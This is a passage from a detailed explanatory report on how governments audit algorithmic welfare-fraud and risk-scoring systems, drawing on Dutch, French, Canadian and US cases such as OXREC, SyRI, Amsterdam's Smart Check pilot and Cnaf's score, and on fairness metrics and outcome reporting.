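| One rare combination of facts gives an absurd score | Only if the auditor tries it | Easy to find in a small model, harder in a large one | Complaints may point to it |
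| The office trained the model on tip-offs | No | No | Yes |
| Inspectors follow the list without thinking | No | No | Yes |

For a simple model, the first two columns are almost the same. In a logistic regression, an auditor who submits a household with every input at zero can calculate w₀ from its score. She then switches on one input at a time, and each change in the logarithm of the odds gives her one more weight. Two cases would reveal both of town A's weights, and a few dozen would be enough for Cnaf's model. This works only if the office returns exact scores. If it answers just "flagged" or "not flagged", the auditor needs many more cases and gets only approximate weights.

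Casper and colleagues' case for deeper access is strongest for larger models. Nobody can try every possible input, and an auditor who sees only answers can't tell whether a good one came from the model or from a filter placed after it. A system may also pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still rely on biased reasoning. An auditor with the weights can calculate which small changes to an input would do most to cause a failure, instead of guessing.

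Most of their examples are image-recognition networks and language models. For a fraud score with 17 inputs, their points about data and records matter more, because an auditor can use these to trace a fault to a decision somebody made. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box tests, because they provide evidence about the actual system and work on any type of model. The two papers are compatible, and both require an auditor to do more than read documents.

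In practice, outsiders rarely get more than minimal access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, external examiners of the most advanced commercial models often have only black-box access, and the developer decides whether they get even that. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the typical black-box investigator is a regulator who arrives after an incident. These papers are mostly about private companies, but a parliament can give its auditors a legal right to examine the government's own systems.

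Auditors can have deep access to a model without receiving a copy of it. Casper and colleagues suggest letting them work at the developer's premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear plants. Alternatively, auditors could write their tests using a mock model and mock data, and the developer would run them on the real model and data. This protects secrets well but relies on the developer to report the results honestly.

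### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, an independent body that audits central government, carried out one of the broadest examinations so far. It first drew up a list of requirements in *Understanding algorithms* (2021), because the government had none. In *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), it applied them to nine algorithms in use. It picked systems with a large effect on people or businesses and a high risk of misuse, so the results don't describe government algorithms in general.

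Seven of the nine algorithms were technically simple, such as decision trees that apply the rules for housing benefit. The two complex ones were a program that checks passport photos and a police system that learns from past crime to predict where incidents are likely. According to the full Dutch report, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), the auditors read documents, interviewed staff and could look at the models. They rated each safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective, and then estimated the remaining risk.

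The three algorithms that passed the audit were all simple. One helps decide who is medically fit to drive, one matches traffic fines to addresses, and one sends municipalities signals for checks on welfare payments. Another three failed mainly because the agencies could not show who was able to change the algorithm or its data, a problem that publishing the code would not have revealed.

The police system, a search tool for migrants' records and the photo checker failed on several counts. The agency responsible for the photo checker had outsourced it under a contract with no clear terms about the algorithm. The agency did not know which features the program used and could not check whether it still worked or whether it rejected photos of people of some nationalities more often. The auditors did not consider most of the other algorithms black boxes and could explain in outline how they worked.

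The audit provides much weaker evidence on whether the systems treated people fairly. If the police used to patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, their system could repeat town C's mistake. The auditors pointed out this danger and found that the police did not check for it, but the auditors did not measure it either. Most of the agencies had no such checks, so the auditors concluded only that they could not rule out bias. They also left open whether a risk model for pandemic subsidies led to correct approvals and refusals, because the agency had not analyzed this. The audit shows citizens whether anyone monitored these systems, but not how often the systems selected particular groups.

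The state secretary for digitalization asked officials in the ministries concerned whether the six algorithms that failed the audit could stay in use while the agencies fixed them, and was satisfied with the assurances she received. Several agencies disputed the findings. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) calls the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying. In written answers to the Tweede Kamer (2022), the minister objected that the auditors had judged the police under general privacy law, when a separate law governs police data. That may be fair criticism of the privacy rating, but it doesn't excuse the missing check for bias.

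In its broader 2024 survey, the Netherlands Court of Audit found that organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half their AI systems. The survey relied on the organisations' own answers.

### A correct formula and faulty software

The Dutch justice inspectorate, Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, examined a single system in depth in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, published in February 2026. The system, OXREC, was a formula that the probation service had used since 2018 to estimate whether a suspect or convicted person would reoffend within two years. Staff used it about 43,500 times a year and included the results in their reports to judges.

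Researchers had published the formula with all its weights, which is more than citizens get for most learned systems. But the inspectors compared it with the service's program code, design documents and version history, and found that from the start the software had applied the formula for prisoners to people who were not in prison, and vice versa. It also used a weight of 0.512 for drug problems instead of the published 0.571. In seven years, nobody could have found these errors by studying the published formula alone.

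To measure the effect, the inspectors simulated every possible combination of answers. The faults, together with the way the service had left out two of the original inputs, put about 21 percent of cases in a different risk category for general reoffending. The category was too low in 14 percent of cases and too high in 7 percent. The shares may differ among real suspects, since some combinations are more common than others.

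This is a good argument for publishing the running code of a learned system, because the weights were already public but the code was not. Black-box access might also have been enough, because an auditor could have entered the same person as a prisoner and then as a non-prisoner, and compared both results with the published formula.

The inspectors also found that the Dutch definitions of 11 of the 13 inputs differed from those in the data used to derive the weights, which covered Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009. In the Swedish data, for example, a person counted as employed after at least four hours of paid work a month, whereas Dutch staff also counted volunteering and looking after children. The problem was in neither the code nor the weights, so someone had to read the Dutch definitions alongside the original research to discover it.

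The inspectors warned the probation service in July 2025, and it began to correct the software. By the time the report came out, it had stopped using the systems, according to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026).

### What the judges could examine

The inspectors found OXREC estimates in 97 published court rulings. A judge who reads such an estimate sees a percentage and a risk category, and cannot tell from either that a formula was swapped. Courts can order disclosure and question witnesses, but they have used these powers very unevenly.

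In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had almost nothing to examine because the vendor of COMPAS treated its weights as a trade secret. Eric Loomis had been sentenced to six years in prison by a judge who mentioned his high COMPAS scores. In 2016 the court rejected his challenge, partly because he could check his own answers to the questionnaire and because the score was not the deciding factor. It required future reports to warn judges about the secrecy and about studies suggesting that such scores may treat minorities unfairly. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. Nobody involved had enough information to find a fault in the score, so the case exposed none. The court's reliance on Loomis's ability to check his answers also looks weak after OXREC, where correct answers went into the wrong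 formula.

The Dutch judges who struck down the SyRI legislation in 2020 could not verify how the system worked. The organizations that sued feared that it searched for patterns and learned from data. The state replied that SyRI only compared records against set indicators, but gave the court no way to check this. The law allowed the use of 17 categories of data, and the state did not tell people that it had analyzed theirs. The court held that the law was too opaque to justify the intrusion into private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The state's refusal to disclose was therefore central evidence against the state. This gives authorities a strong reason to disclose, but the public never found out whether SyRI discriminated.

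In Houston, teachers' jobs depended on value-added scores, which estimate how much a teacher has contributed to pupils' test results. A private company calculated the scores with secret software, and the school district could not verify them. The teachers' experts saw more of the code than any teacher could, but they could not verify a score either. This is unsurprising, because each score depends on the results of many other teachers' pupils. The district had explained that correcting one teacher's data would mean paying for a new analysis of all teachers, which might change all the other scores.

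In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial, noting that an error of a hundredth of a point could change a teacher's rating. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify. The district's own admissions and the experts' testimony were the decisive evidence, and no one had to show that a particular score was wrong.

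Experts were able to examine a system most fully in Idaho, which used a formula to set the budgets of adults with developmental disabilities under Medicaid, the US public health programme for people with low incomes. The state first called the formula a trade secret, but a federal court ordered the state to disclose it. The formula was simple enough for a spreadsheet, but the most serious fault was in the data. The state had fitted the formula to past cases after discarding about two thirds of the records because of errors and gaps. Its own tests had also shown unexplained differences between regions. In 2016 the court ruled that the budgets violated the recipients' right to fair procedure.

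In 2016, Arkansas replaced nurses' judgment with an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received under Medicaid. One woman with cerebral palsy went from 56 hours a week to 32. The system was rule-based, meaning that people had written the rules for sorting patients into groups. During the litigation, testimony and recalculated cases revealed that the software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly and that the vendor had installed a version that ignored problems related to diabetes. A careful reader of the code could probably have found both errors. In 2018 a state judge blocked the algorithm on the separate ground that the state had adopted it without proper public notice.

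A lawsuit is a slow way to test software. The people in Idaho and Arkansas needed lawyers willing to work for them for years, and in both states the cuts came before the lawsuits. But a court can make an official answer questions under oath, which few auditors can do.

### Canada's right to test vendors' software

Canada tries to prevent the situation in Houston, where the public body could not examine a system it was paying for. Under clause 6.2.5 of its 2019 directive (6.2.6 since 2025), a department that uses proprietary software must obtain and keep every released version. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also requires that the government keep the right to access and test the system for a specific audit, investigation, enforcement action or court case. The government may authorize outside parties to do this work, with safeguards against leaks.

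Keeping old versions of a system lets an expert run the one that handled a claimant's case, even if she appeals two years after the decision. A clause requiring this would also have helped the Dutch agency with its passport photos.

The clause has gaps for learned systems. It covers "software components", which should include a model file delivered with the program, but it does not mention the vendor's training data, so an examiner could miss a mistake like town C's. The right also belongs to the government, so a claimant can't invoke it on her own. No department appears to have published an audit under the clause, and it is unclear whether departments have never used it or have kept the results private.

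### Faking an audit

An office could deceive auditors, which researchers call fairwashing, by showing them a harmless model and using another one on claimants. If the auditors only send in cases, the office can do the same without a second model by recognizing the test cases and changing its answers.

Suppose town A flags 60 percent of immigrants and 10 percent of other people, and an auditor submits 100 cases from each group. Each false answer changes one group's rate by one percentage point, so the office has to falsify at least 50 of the 200 answers to hide the gap.

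*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) proposes that auditors collect some true answers from independent sources and compare them with the audited body's answers. In town A, the true answers could come from people who had used data protection law to request their scores. If the auditor knows the true answer for ten random cases out of the 200, and 50 answers are false, she has only about a 5 percent chance of missing them all. But if the real gap is 4 points, four false answers are enough to hide it, and she will miss all four about 81 percent of the time.

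*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol in which the auditor queries the model "in an oblivious manner", which generally means that the provider can't see which cases she is asking about. An office that can't pick out the test cases has to falsify its answers more widely to deceive her. If town A had 5,000 immigrants and 5,000 other people on benefits, hiding the gap across all of them would take at least 2,500 false answers, and any of those people might later expose one. The protocol requires no change to the model.

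None of this would help in town C, where the office could answer every question honestly. Deeper access makes some frauds harder, since an auditor can recalculate scores from past files and compare them with the list of people inspectors visited. The office could still choose which files to show her, so she should draw the sample herself. Cryptographic proofs can also confirm that the audited model is the one in use.

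### Who pays the auditor, and who checks the summary

An auditing firm that depends on its clients' fees has a reason not to upset them. Casper and colleagues point to financial auditing, where US law restricts conflicts of interest and a public board sets common standards. Canada's rules for reviewing automated decision systems are looser. A department chooses its own reviewers and may choose a contractor that it pays.

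Public auditors don't depend on fees, but they can be dependent in other ways. The inspectorate that examined OXREC belongs to the justice ministry, which is also responsible for probation, but it still published findings that the service's director called "very confrontational". Complete outsiders are more independent but often lack access. El Aazani and colleagues judged Rotterdam's welfare model without a commission from the city, using material that journalists had already obtained. This was largely enough to judge which inputs were acceptable. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that internal teams have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users often notice behaviour that does not appear in controlled tests. A government that wants reliable audits therefore needs both internal and outside scrutiny.

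Most citizens will read only a summary of an audit, and summaries can misstate the findings. Inspectors compared the probation service's faulty software with a correct version and counted how often the risk category changed. DutchNews.nl reported that the system "gets it wrong 20% of the time", but the inspectors had not measured how often its predictions came true, and even a correctly installed formula will misjudge many people.

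Readers can catch this mistake because the inspectorate published its method and detailed results, including the two conflicting weights for drug problems. Casper and colleagues likewise want auditors to disclose their access and methods. Such disclosure would also help readers judge more favourable results. Auditors found that the Dutch driving-fitness algorithm "meets all the basic requirements", but a driver who has lost a licence would want to know that they based this verdict on documents and interviews.

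## Reporting outcomes: who is selected and how often the system is wrong

An audit describes a system as it was when the auditors looked. Authorities can also regularly publish whom the system selected, what the checks found and what happened afterwards. They can do this without releasing weights or personal records. Even town C would soon discover from such results that its score was no better than a random draw.

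The best evidence for outcome reporting comes from Amsterdam. The city was unusually open about its welfare model and tested it carefully before using it, but the most serious problems appeared only when the city counted results for real applicants.

### An open and carefully tested model

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read every welfare application and can pass suspicious ones to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. An official quoted in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) said that more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing a learned system, Smart Check, to take over the caseworkers' first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of cases and save 2.4 million euros a year.

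The city chose an explainable boosting machine. Like Rotterdam's model, it uses boosted decision trees, but most of its trees consider only one input each. The score is mainly a sum of separate contributions, so a reader can plot each input's contribution as a curve. Smart Check had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out sex, nationality, age and postcode. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

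Amsterdam released the code and documents immediately when journalists requested them in January 2023. Similar requests elsewhere had taken a year or more, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The journalists also received several versions of the model.

The city had trained the system on about 3,400 past investigations. Staff had labelled more than half of these cases "investigation-worthy", a judgment that the city admitted was partly subjective. In ordinary work, caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people.

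In 2022 the city ran the original model on the previous year's applications, and staff re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. In one set of results, it flagged 53.04 percent of non-Dutch applicants and 34.58 percent of Dutch applicants, counting both correct and wrong flags.

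The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which few authorities do before introducing a model. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### Reweighting the past

The city tried to correct the model by changing how much each past case counted in training. In the notation used earlier, training then looks for

ŵ = the w that minimises Σᵢ vᵢ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ; w)),

where vᵢ is the importance of case i. Suppose that the records contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of them investigation-worthy, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them investigation-worthy. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the other 60 Western applicants as 0.83, the Western group looks half worthy and half not. The opposite adjustment does the same for the non-Western group. The model then gains much less from inputs that merely hint at nationality.

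Amsterdam adjusted its model along these lines, and afterwards the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests it was also 20 percent more accurate than the caseworkers. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined, widened. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the model could still treat women with a migration background unfairly, even if its results looked fair for migrants and for women as a whole.

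The city's data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, wanted the city to stop.

### What the pilot showed

The city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications in 2023. It was 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants. Both biases had reversed since the first test. The model also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and the investigators found problems about as often as before.

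Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. Some of the team had wanted another year to improve the model. The city estimated that it had spent about 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for Deloitte.

Nobody could have learned this from the code, the weights or the city's documents, which had all been available before the pilot. The model had also passed a test on real past applications.

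A difference between the training cases and new applications can explain the excess of investigations. Suppose that half of the training cases deserved investigation, but only 7 percent of new applications do. A score of 0.56 means odds of 56 to 44, or 1.27. Multiplying by 7/93 to allow for the lower rate gives odds of about 0.10, or a probability of 9 percent. Investigators would then find nothing wrong with about nine in ten people who scored just above the threshold. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was probably too low. Raising it would have reduced the number of wrongful flags, but the low threshold does not explain why they now fell on different groups.

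Part of the reversal may be chance. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. An unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large in about 15 percent of pilots. If the model had wrongly flagged 240 men and 293 women, the ratio would be the same, but an unbiased model would produce such a gap in less than 1 percent of pilots. Readers therefore need the counts behind the 22 percent, which the journalists released with their analysis.

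The city's public description of Smart Check omits the pilot's results. In the national Algorithm Register, the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness* (the title is an automatic translation) lists the system as out of use. The city last changed the entry in September 2025 but still writes that the model treats groups "more equally" than existing practice and judges applications better than a staff member. The pilot's results contradicted the second claim and cast serious doubt on the first.

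### Four ways to count the errors

Whether a model treats two groups equally depends on what one counts. Every application falls into one of four categories. A true positive (TP) is an application that the model rightly flagged, and a false positive (FP) is one that it wrongly flagged. A true negative (TN) is an application that the model rightly left alone, and a false negative (FN) is one that it should have flagged but didn't. These are the results for Amsterdam's original model:

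| Measure | Question | Formula | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | How many of all applicants does the model flag? | (TP + FP) / all | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | How many flagged applicants had nothing wrong? | FP / (TP + FP) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive rate | How many applicants with nothing wrong does it flag? | FP / (FP + TN) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
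| False positive share | How many of all applicants does it wrongly flag? | FP / all | 13.70% | 17.68% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three of the measures. But the false discovery rate was higher for Dutch applicants, meaning that those the model flagged were more likely to have done nothing wrong. A city that wanted to deny bias against migrants could have published only that figure without saying anything false. If it publishes all four counts for each group, readers can calculate every measure themselves.

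Lighthouse Reports does not say which of the city's datasets these figures describe. The figures imply that about 47 percent of the Dutch applications and 60 percent of the others deserved investigation. These rates are much closer to those in the training data than to those in the normal flow of applications.

Amsterdam chose to equalize the false positive share to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This aim is reasonable, but the measure does not account for how many people in each group have done nothing wrong. If the city had brought the false positive share to 14 percent in both groups, then at the rates implied above, the model would have flagged 26 percent of blameless Dutch applicants and 35 percent of blameless non-Dutch ones. An honest applicant would probably care more about these rates than about the false positive share.

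### Why equality on every measure is impossible

The measures are linked by a simple identity. If p is the share of a group's applications that really deserve investigation, then

false positive share = share flagged × false discovery rate = (1 − p) × false positive rate.

Unless the model never flags anyone wrongly, equal false positive shares require unequal false positive rates when p differs between two groups, so the four measures can't all be equal across the groups. Suppose two groups each submit 1,000 applications, and 100 in group 1 and 300 in group 2 deserve investigation. The table compares two possible models.

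| | Model A, group 1 | Model A, group 2 | Model B, group 1 | Model B, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged | 80 | 80 | 60 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | 120 | 120 | 90 | 70 |
| Share flagged | 20% | 20% | 15% | 25% |
| False discovery rate | 60% | 60% | 60% | 28% |
| False positive rate | 13.3% | 17.1% | 10% | 10% |
| False positive share | 12% | 12% | 9% | 7% |

Model A gives the two groups equal results on three measures, but it flags blameless people in group 2 more often and finds only 27 percent of the problem applications there, compared with 80 percent in group 1. Model B flags blameless people in both groups at the same rate and finds 60 percent of the problem applications in each, but the groups' results differ on the other three measures. Someone has to choose between A and B, and members of Cnaf's ethics committee made the same point about Cnaf's risk score in October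 2025.

A more accurate model can narrow every gap, so the journalists overstate the conflict between measures when they argue that narrowing the gap on the false positive rate will always widen it on another measure. If Amsterdam's original model had made no mistakes, the gaps on the three error measures would have vanished, and the gap in the share flagged would have fallen from 18 points to 13. The conflict is sharpest when a city can't improve accuracy and has to decide who bears the mistakes.

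### Results without personal records

Amsterdam could not legally give the journalists the applicants' records, so they designed tests and sent the code to the city, where officials ran it on the real data and returned only totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this as the first such arrangement that the journalists know of.

The journalists asked for the four counts in eight comparisons, which covered sex, Dutch citizenship, Western citizenship, full-time parenthood, part-time parenthood, and whether an applicant was under 30, 40 or 50. The city supplied results for the training and test records, the first test on past applications and the live pilot, each before and after reweighting. If no combination is missing, there are 48 comparisons between two groups, or 384 numbers. These would fit on a few pages and describe no individual applicant. They let the journalists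 follow the bias from one stage to the next and discover an effect on parents that the city had missed.

The arrangement took a lot of time, and the city could have made up the numbers. Lighthouse Reports found no sign of this, and the results largely agreed with unpublished internal reports. More worryingly, the city could not reproduce its own division of the records into training and test data. If some test records had also been used in training, the model would have looked better than it was. The new results for the reweighted model also differed from the city's bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the conclusions were much the same.

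An authority can largely avoid the reproduction problem by storing the list of test records, the random seed and the exact version of the model. An outside auditor could address the question of trust by watching the tests run. The choice of tests also matters, because the eight comparisons each cover a single characteristic and so don't answer de Zwart's question about women with a migration background.

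### What a usable report would contain

Journalists should not have to negotiate for these figures. An authority could publish them once or twice a year, using the entries below. The last column shows which entries are among the indicators Cnaf announced in January 2026 for its new score.

| Entry | What the authority publishes | Announced by Cnaf? |
|---|---|---|
| Selections | People scored, selected and checked, by group | Over- and under-representation in checks, by group |
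| Findings | Overpayment, underpayment, fraud or nothing wrong, by group | Overall only |
| Comparison | The same findings for a random sample | Yes, and for households receiving the most money |
| Money | Sums found, collected and paid to claimants, and the cost of checks | Average and median sums found |
| Appeals | Appeals lodged, decided and won, by group | No |
| Human choice | High scores that officials did not check, with reasons | Yes, by score and group, without reasons |
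| Versions | Dates of every change to model, threshold or checking rules | Not as an indicator |

The authority needs to count selections and checks separately. The Défenseur des droits' *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026) distinguishes between over-targeting a group and checking it too often. A high score does little harm if nobody acts on it. The number of checks also affects who gets one, and it can change considerably. According to La Quadrature du Net, Cnaf's score triggered 254,158 checks in 2021, about 50% more than in 2024.

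Outcome reports should list separately the checks that found nothing wrong. The Défenseur des droits says most people checked have committed neither fraud nor error, and compares 49,000 fraud findings with 2.5 million checks by the family benefits offices in 2024. Fraud findings were rare, but many of the other checks may have found honest mistakes. In the same report, the Défenseur cites a clearer figure, an anomaly rate of about 8 percent when the health insurance fund examined people's bank statements, and questions whether so few findings justify the intrusion.

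Checking a random sample shows how much the score raises the hit rate, the share of checks that find an error. It also helps the authority estimate the false positive rate, because investigators usually learn nothing about the people they don't check. In Amsterdam's results, an application that the model had not flagged counted as a true negative if caseworkers agreed, so the false positive rate depended partly on the judgment the model was meant to improve. An authority that uses random checks to estimate p, the share of people with an error, can instead calculate the rate by dividing the share of each group that was wrongly flagged by 1 − p.

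The amount an office identifies as overpaid is different from the amount it collects. According to an information report from the Assemblée nationale, fraudulent overpayments are particularly hard to recover. The table should also include money owed to claimants, because otherwise a check that leads to a family receiving 800 euros looks like a failure.

Appeals take time, so the authority should group them by the year of the original check and update earlier reports. When a claimant wins, the authority must also correct the findings, because it may have counted the overturned decision as a success. A low number of successful appeals does not prove the system is accurate, since many people never appeal.

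The report must give separate figures for each version of the system. If one version wrongly flags 10 percent of men and 20 percent of women, and the next wrongly flags 20 percent of men and 10 percent of women among similar numbers of people, the combined figure is about 15 percent for both. Amsterdam's first test and live pilot were biased in opposite directions, and combining their results would have hidden much of the bias.

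The report should also cover people whom officials select without a model. After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to having caseworkers select people, although its own analysis had found that the caseworkers' mistakes fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals. By June 2025 the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. If the public sees error rates only for algorithms, an authority can avoid criticism by returning to a process that nobody measures.

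### What Cnaf has promised and published

The French fund could readily produce most of this information. Every year it checks about 6,000 randomly chosen files, and the national audit court examines whether it follows the protocol. The fund will also monitor nine characteristics of the households it checks, including family situation, nationality, disability, student status and self-employment.

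In June 2025, members of Cnaf's ethics committee asked for a detailed explanation of why some groups were over-represented among people with high scores. Figures from the model in live use will be more informative than the earlier study of scores. A Cnaf working group concluded that high scores from the new model may not predict who gets checked in the same way as the old model's did, because prefilled declarations have changed both the errors and the checks.

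The most important omission from Cnaf's plan is the hit rate by group, meaning how often checks on each group find an overpayment. Suppose single parents make up 45 percent of checks. If those checks find an overpayment as often as other checks do, the score is about equally reliable for both groups. If they find one much less often, Cnaf is putting single parents through more needless checks for each overpayment it discovers. Knowing that single parents are over-represented isn't enough to tell which is happening. The plan also omits appeals and the amount of money collected.

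Cnaf will report how many high-scoring files remain unchecked after several months, as a sign that inspectors don't simply follow the list. But since March 2026 the minimum interval between two score-based checks has been 24 months, up from 12 or 18. More high-scoring households will therefore be exempt, so the unchecked share could rise even if inspectors follow the list just as closely. Cnaf should count only households that inspectors were allowed to check.

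The plan is to share the results with the ethics committee, with no commitment to publish them. The committee's published minutes may contain some figures, but those of October 2025 give no numbers for the tests of the new model. They record Cnaf's report that it outperformed the old one, both in finding the overpayments it looks for and in the average sum.

Cnaf's *Bilan 2025 de la prévention et de la lutte contre la fraude* (2026), published in April, covers all the fund's checks in 2025. Those checks found 1.27 billion euros in overpayments and 409 million owed to claimants. Money owed to claimants made up 45 percent of the sums corrected by automated checks, but only 12 percent of those corrected by on-the-spot checks. The score triggered nearly half of the on-the-spot checks in 2024, so its focus on overpayments may partly explain the difference, though the totals can't prove it.

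The report does not include how often checks based on the score found anything, or which groups were checked. Detected fraud has risen 45 percent since 2022 while the number of cases has remained stable, which the report attributes to better targeting. That is plausible, but the figures don't separate out the score's contribution, and a specialist unit for large frauds accounted for about 144 million of the 509 million euros detected in 2025.

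Even basic counts help readers check an authority's work. In Cnaf's fraud table, the total for 2023 is 759,183,278 euros, exactly the sum listed elsewhere for all paper checks in 2025. The table also gives 46,866 frauds with an average of 7,981 euros, which comes to about 374 million euros. That figure is consistent with the growth rates in the same table, so somebody must have copied the wrong total.

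The 2025 figures concern the old model. Results for the new one do not appear to have been published by early December 2026. A lower hit rate will not necessarily mean the new model is worse, because Cnaf expects checks to find less in 2026 and 2027 as prefilled declarations prevent errors. If the hit rate fell from 18 to 9 percent for random checks and from 36 to 22 percent for checks selected by the score, the selected checks would find fewer errors, but their hit rate would have risen from 2 to 2.4 times the random rate.

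### Objections to publishing results

Many authorities do not record ethnicity, and collecting it to monitor discrimination creates a sensitive file that someone could misuse. Nationality is an imperfect substitute because Amsterdam's figures, for example, would count a Dutch citizen with Moroccan parents as Dutch, and many victims of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal were the children of migrants. A statistics office that already holds data on parents' birthplaces could match that data with the list of checks and return only totals, much as Amsterdam did for the journalists. Where no such data exist, the authority should state which groups it can't measure.

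Small groups are a problem for privacy and accuracy. If a village office reports that it checked one divorced father and found fraud, his neighbours may know who he is. Leaving that cell blank does not help if readers can subtract the other cells from the total, so the authority may need to merge categories. A random sample of 6,000 files with an 18 percent error rate has a margin of error of about 1 percentage point, but for a group that makes up 3 percent of households, the sample contains about 180 files and the margin is almost 6 points. Combining two years of samples reduces it to 4. An authority can publish these margins, and it is better to wait for more data than to announce a bias that may be due to chance.

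The hardest problem is that the investigators who produce the findings may be biased. Suppose the system flags 100 people in each of two groups, and 40 in each have made a real mistake. If investigators search group 2 harder and count doubtful cases as mistakes, they may record 50 there. The published false discovery rate is then 60 percent for group 1 and 50 percent for group 2, so the system appears to treat group 2 better. Amsterdam's subjective label made this kind of distortion possible in both training and testing. A second investigator can reduce it by re-examining a sample of cases without knowing the person's background or the first result. Successful appeals provide another check. Outcome reporting is impossible without recorded results, which Rotterdam refused to give journalists.

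Critics can also object that the public learns of the harm only after it has happened. Amsterdam's pilot put real applicants through needless investigations, and an earlier test that had no consequences for applicants had not shown which groups would suffer most. But the city found the problem within months and stopped the pilot, whereas Rotterdam used its model for about four years. Starting with a small number of cases and setting limits in advance for when to stop would reduce the harm further.

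An outcome report also contains no information about any one person's file. Claire might read that 64 percent of score-based checks find nothing wrong, and that officials check households like hers twice as often as others. These figures could help her lawyer argue that the system discriminates, or persuade a councillor to ask questions. But she still would not know which of her circumstances raised her score, or whether the office had recorded her income correctly.

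## Explanations to the person affected, and what people make of disclosure

Only the office can tell Claire why it selected her, because the answer depends on what is in her file. French law seems to oblige it to do so. An authority that bases a decision about a person on an algorithm has to say so in the decision, and has to state the algorithm's purpose and the person's right to ask for more information. *Décret no 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017 relatif aux droits des personnes* (2017) requires the authority to give anyone who asks an intelligible explanation, unless a legally protected secret prevents it. The explanation has to cover how the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it processed and where they came from, which parameters and weightings it applied to the person's situation, and what operations it carried out.

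An official could write such an answer for Claire on half a page. Her score put her file high on a list from which an inspector chose. Her wage supplement multiplied her odds of an overpayment by 2.7, and having a son over 19 at home multiplied them by 1.5. The duty to disclose weightings covers much more than source code and comes close to giving her what she wants to know, but it works poorly for some models. In Rotterdam's model, the numbers applied to one person would be 500 leaf values, one from each tree, which would be useless to that person.

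### When the score only triggers a check

In practice, Claire would probably get no answer. *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes* (Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) examines 163 French court rulings from June 2022 to August 2024 in which someone invoked this right. All but two concerned welfare payments, mostly demands that people repay benefits. The argument succeeded once, when a court in Cergy-Pontoise annulled a demand to repay housing benefit because the letter had not mentioned the algorithm.

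The judges nearly always reason that although a score may have led to the check, an official then examined the file and concluded that the claimant owed money, so the decision does not rest on an algorithm. Ducros and colleagues object that this splits a single process in two, since without the score there would have been no check, and without the check no demand. The judges still have a point, because the score has no bearing on whether Claire owes the money. But nobody sends her a letter about the selection, so she has no decision for which she could invoke the right.

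Some judges have made the right even harder to use. In five cases they faulted claimants for not proving that an algorithm had played a part, although the missing notice should have told them. In 37 cases they treated the notice as a formality whose absence does not make a decision unlawful. The French Senate had insisted on the notice in 2016, against the government's wishes, so that people could use the right in practice. Ducros and colleagues suggest that claimants challenge the selection itself, much as the coalition suing Cnaf has done by arguing that the score is a decision.

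Canada's rules may have a similar gap. The April 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive requires departments to explain how and why they made a decision. A general explanation on a website is enough for systems with the lowest impact, but for those with higher impact, the explanation must come with any decision that denies a benefit or service or "involves a regulatory action". The directive also covers scores that lead only to a check. A check does not in itself deny anyone a benefit or service, and it is unclear whether it counts as a regulatory action. A department might therefore have to assess such a system without having to explain it to the people selected for a check.

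### Why a formula is not enough

The EU's Court of Justice has been more generous to people who ask for an explanation. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet found that she couldn't afford it. The credit agency later told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that made her look very creditworthy, though the phone company had apparently received the opposite.

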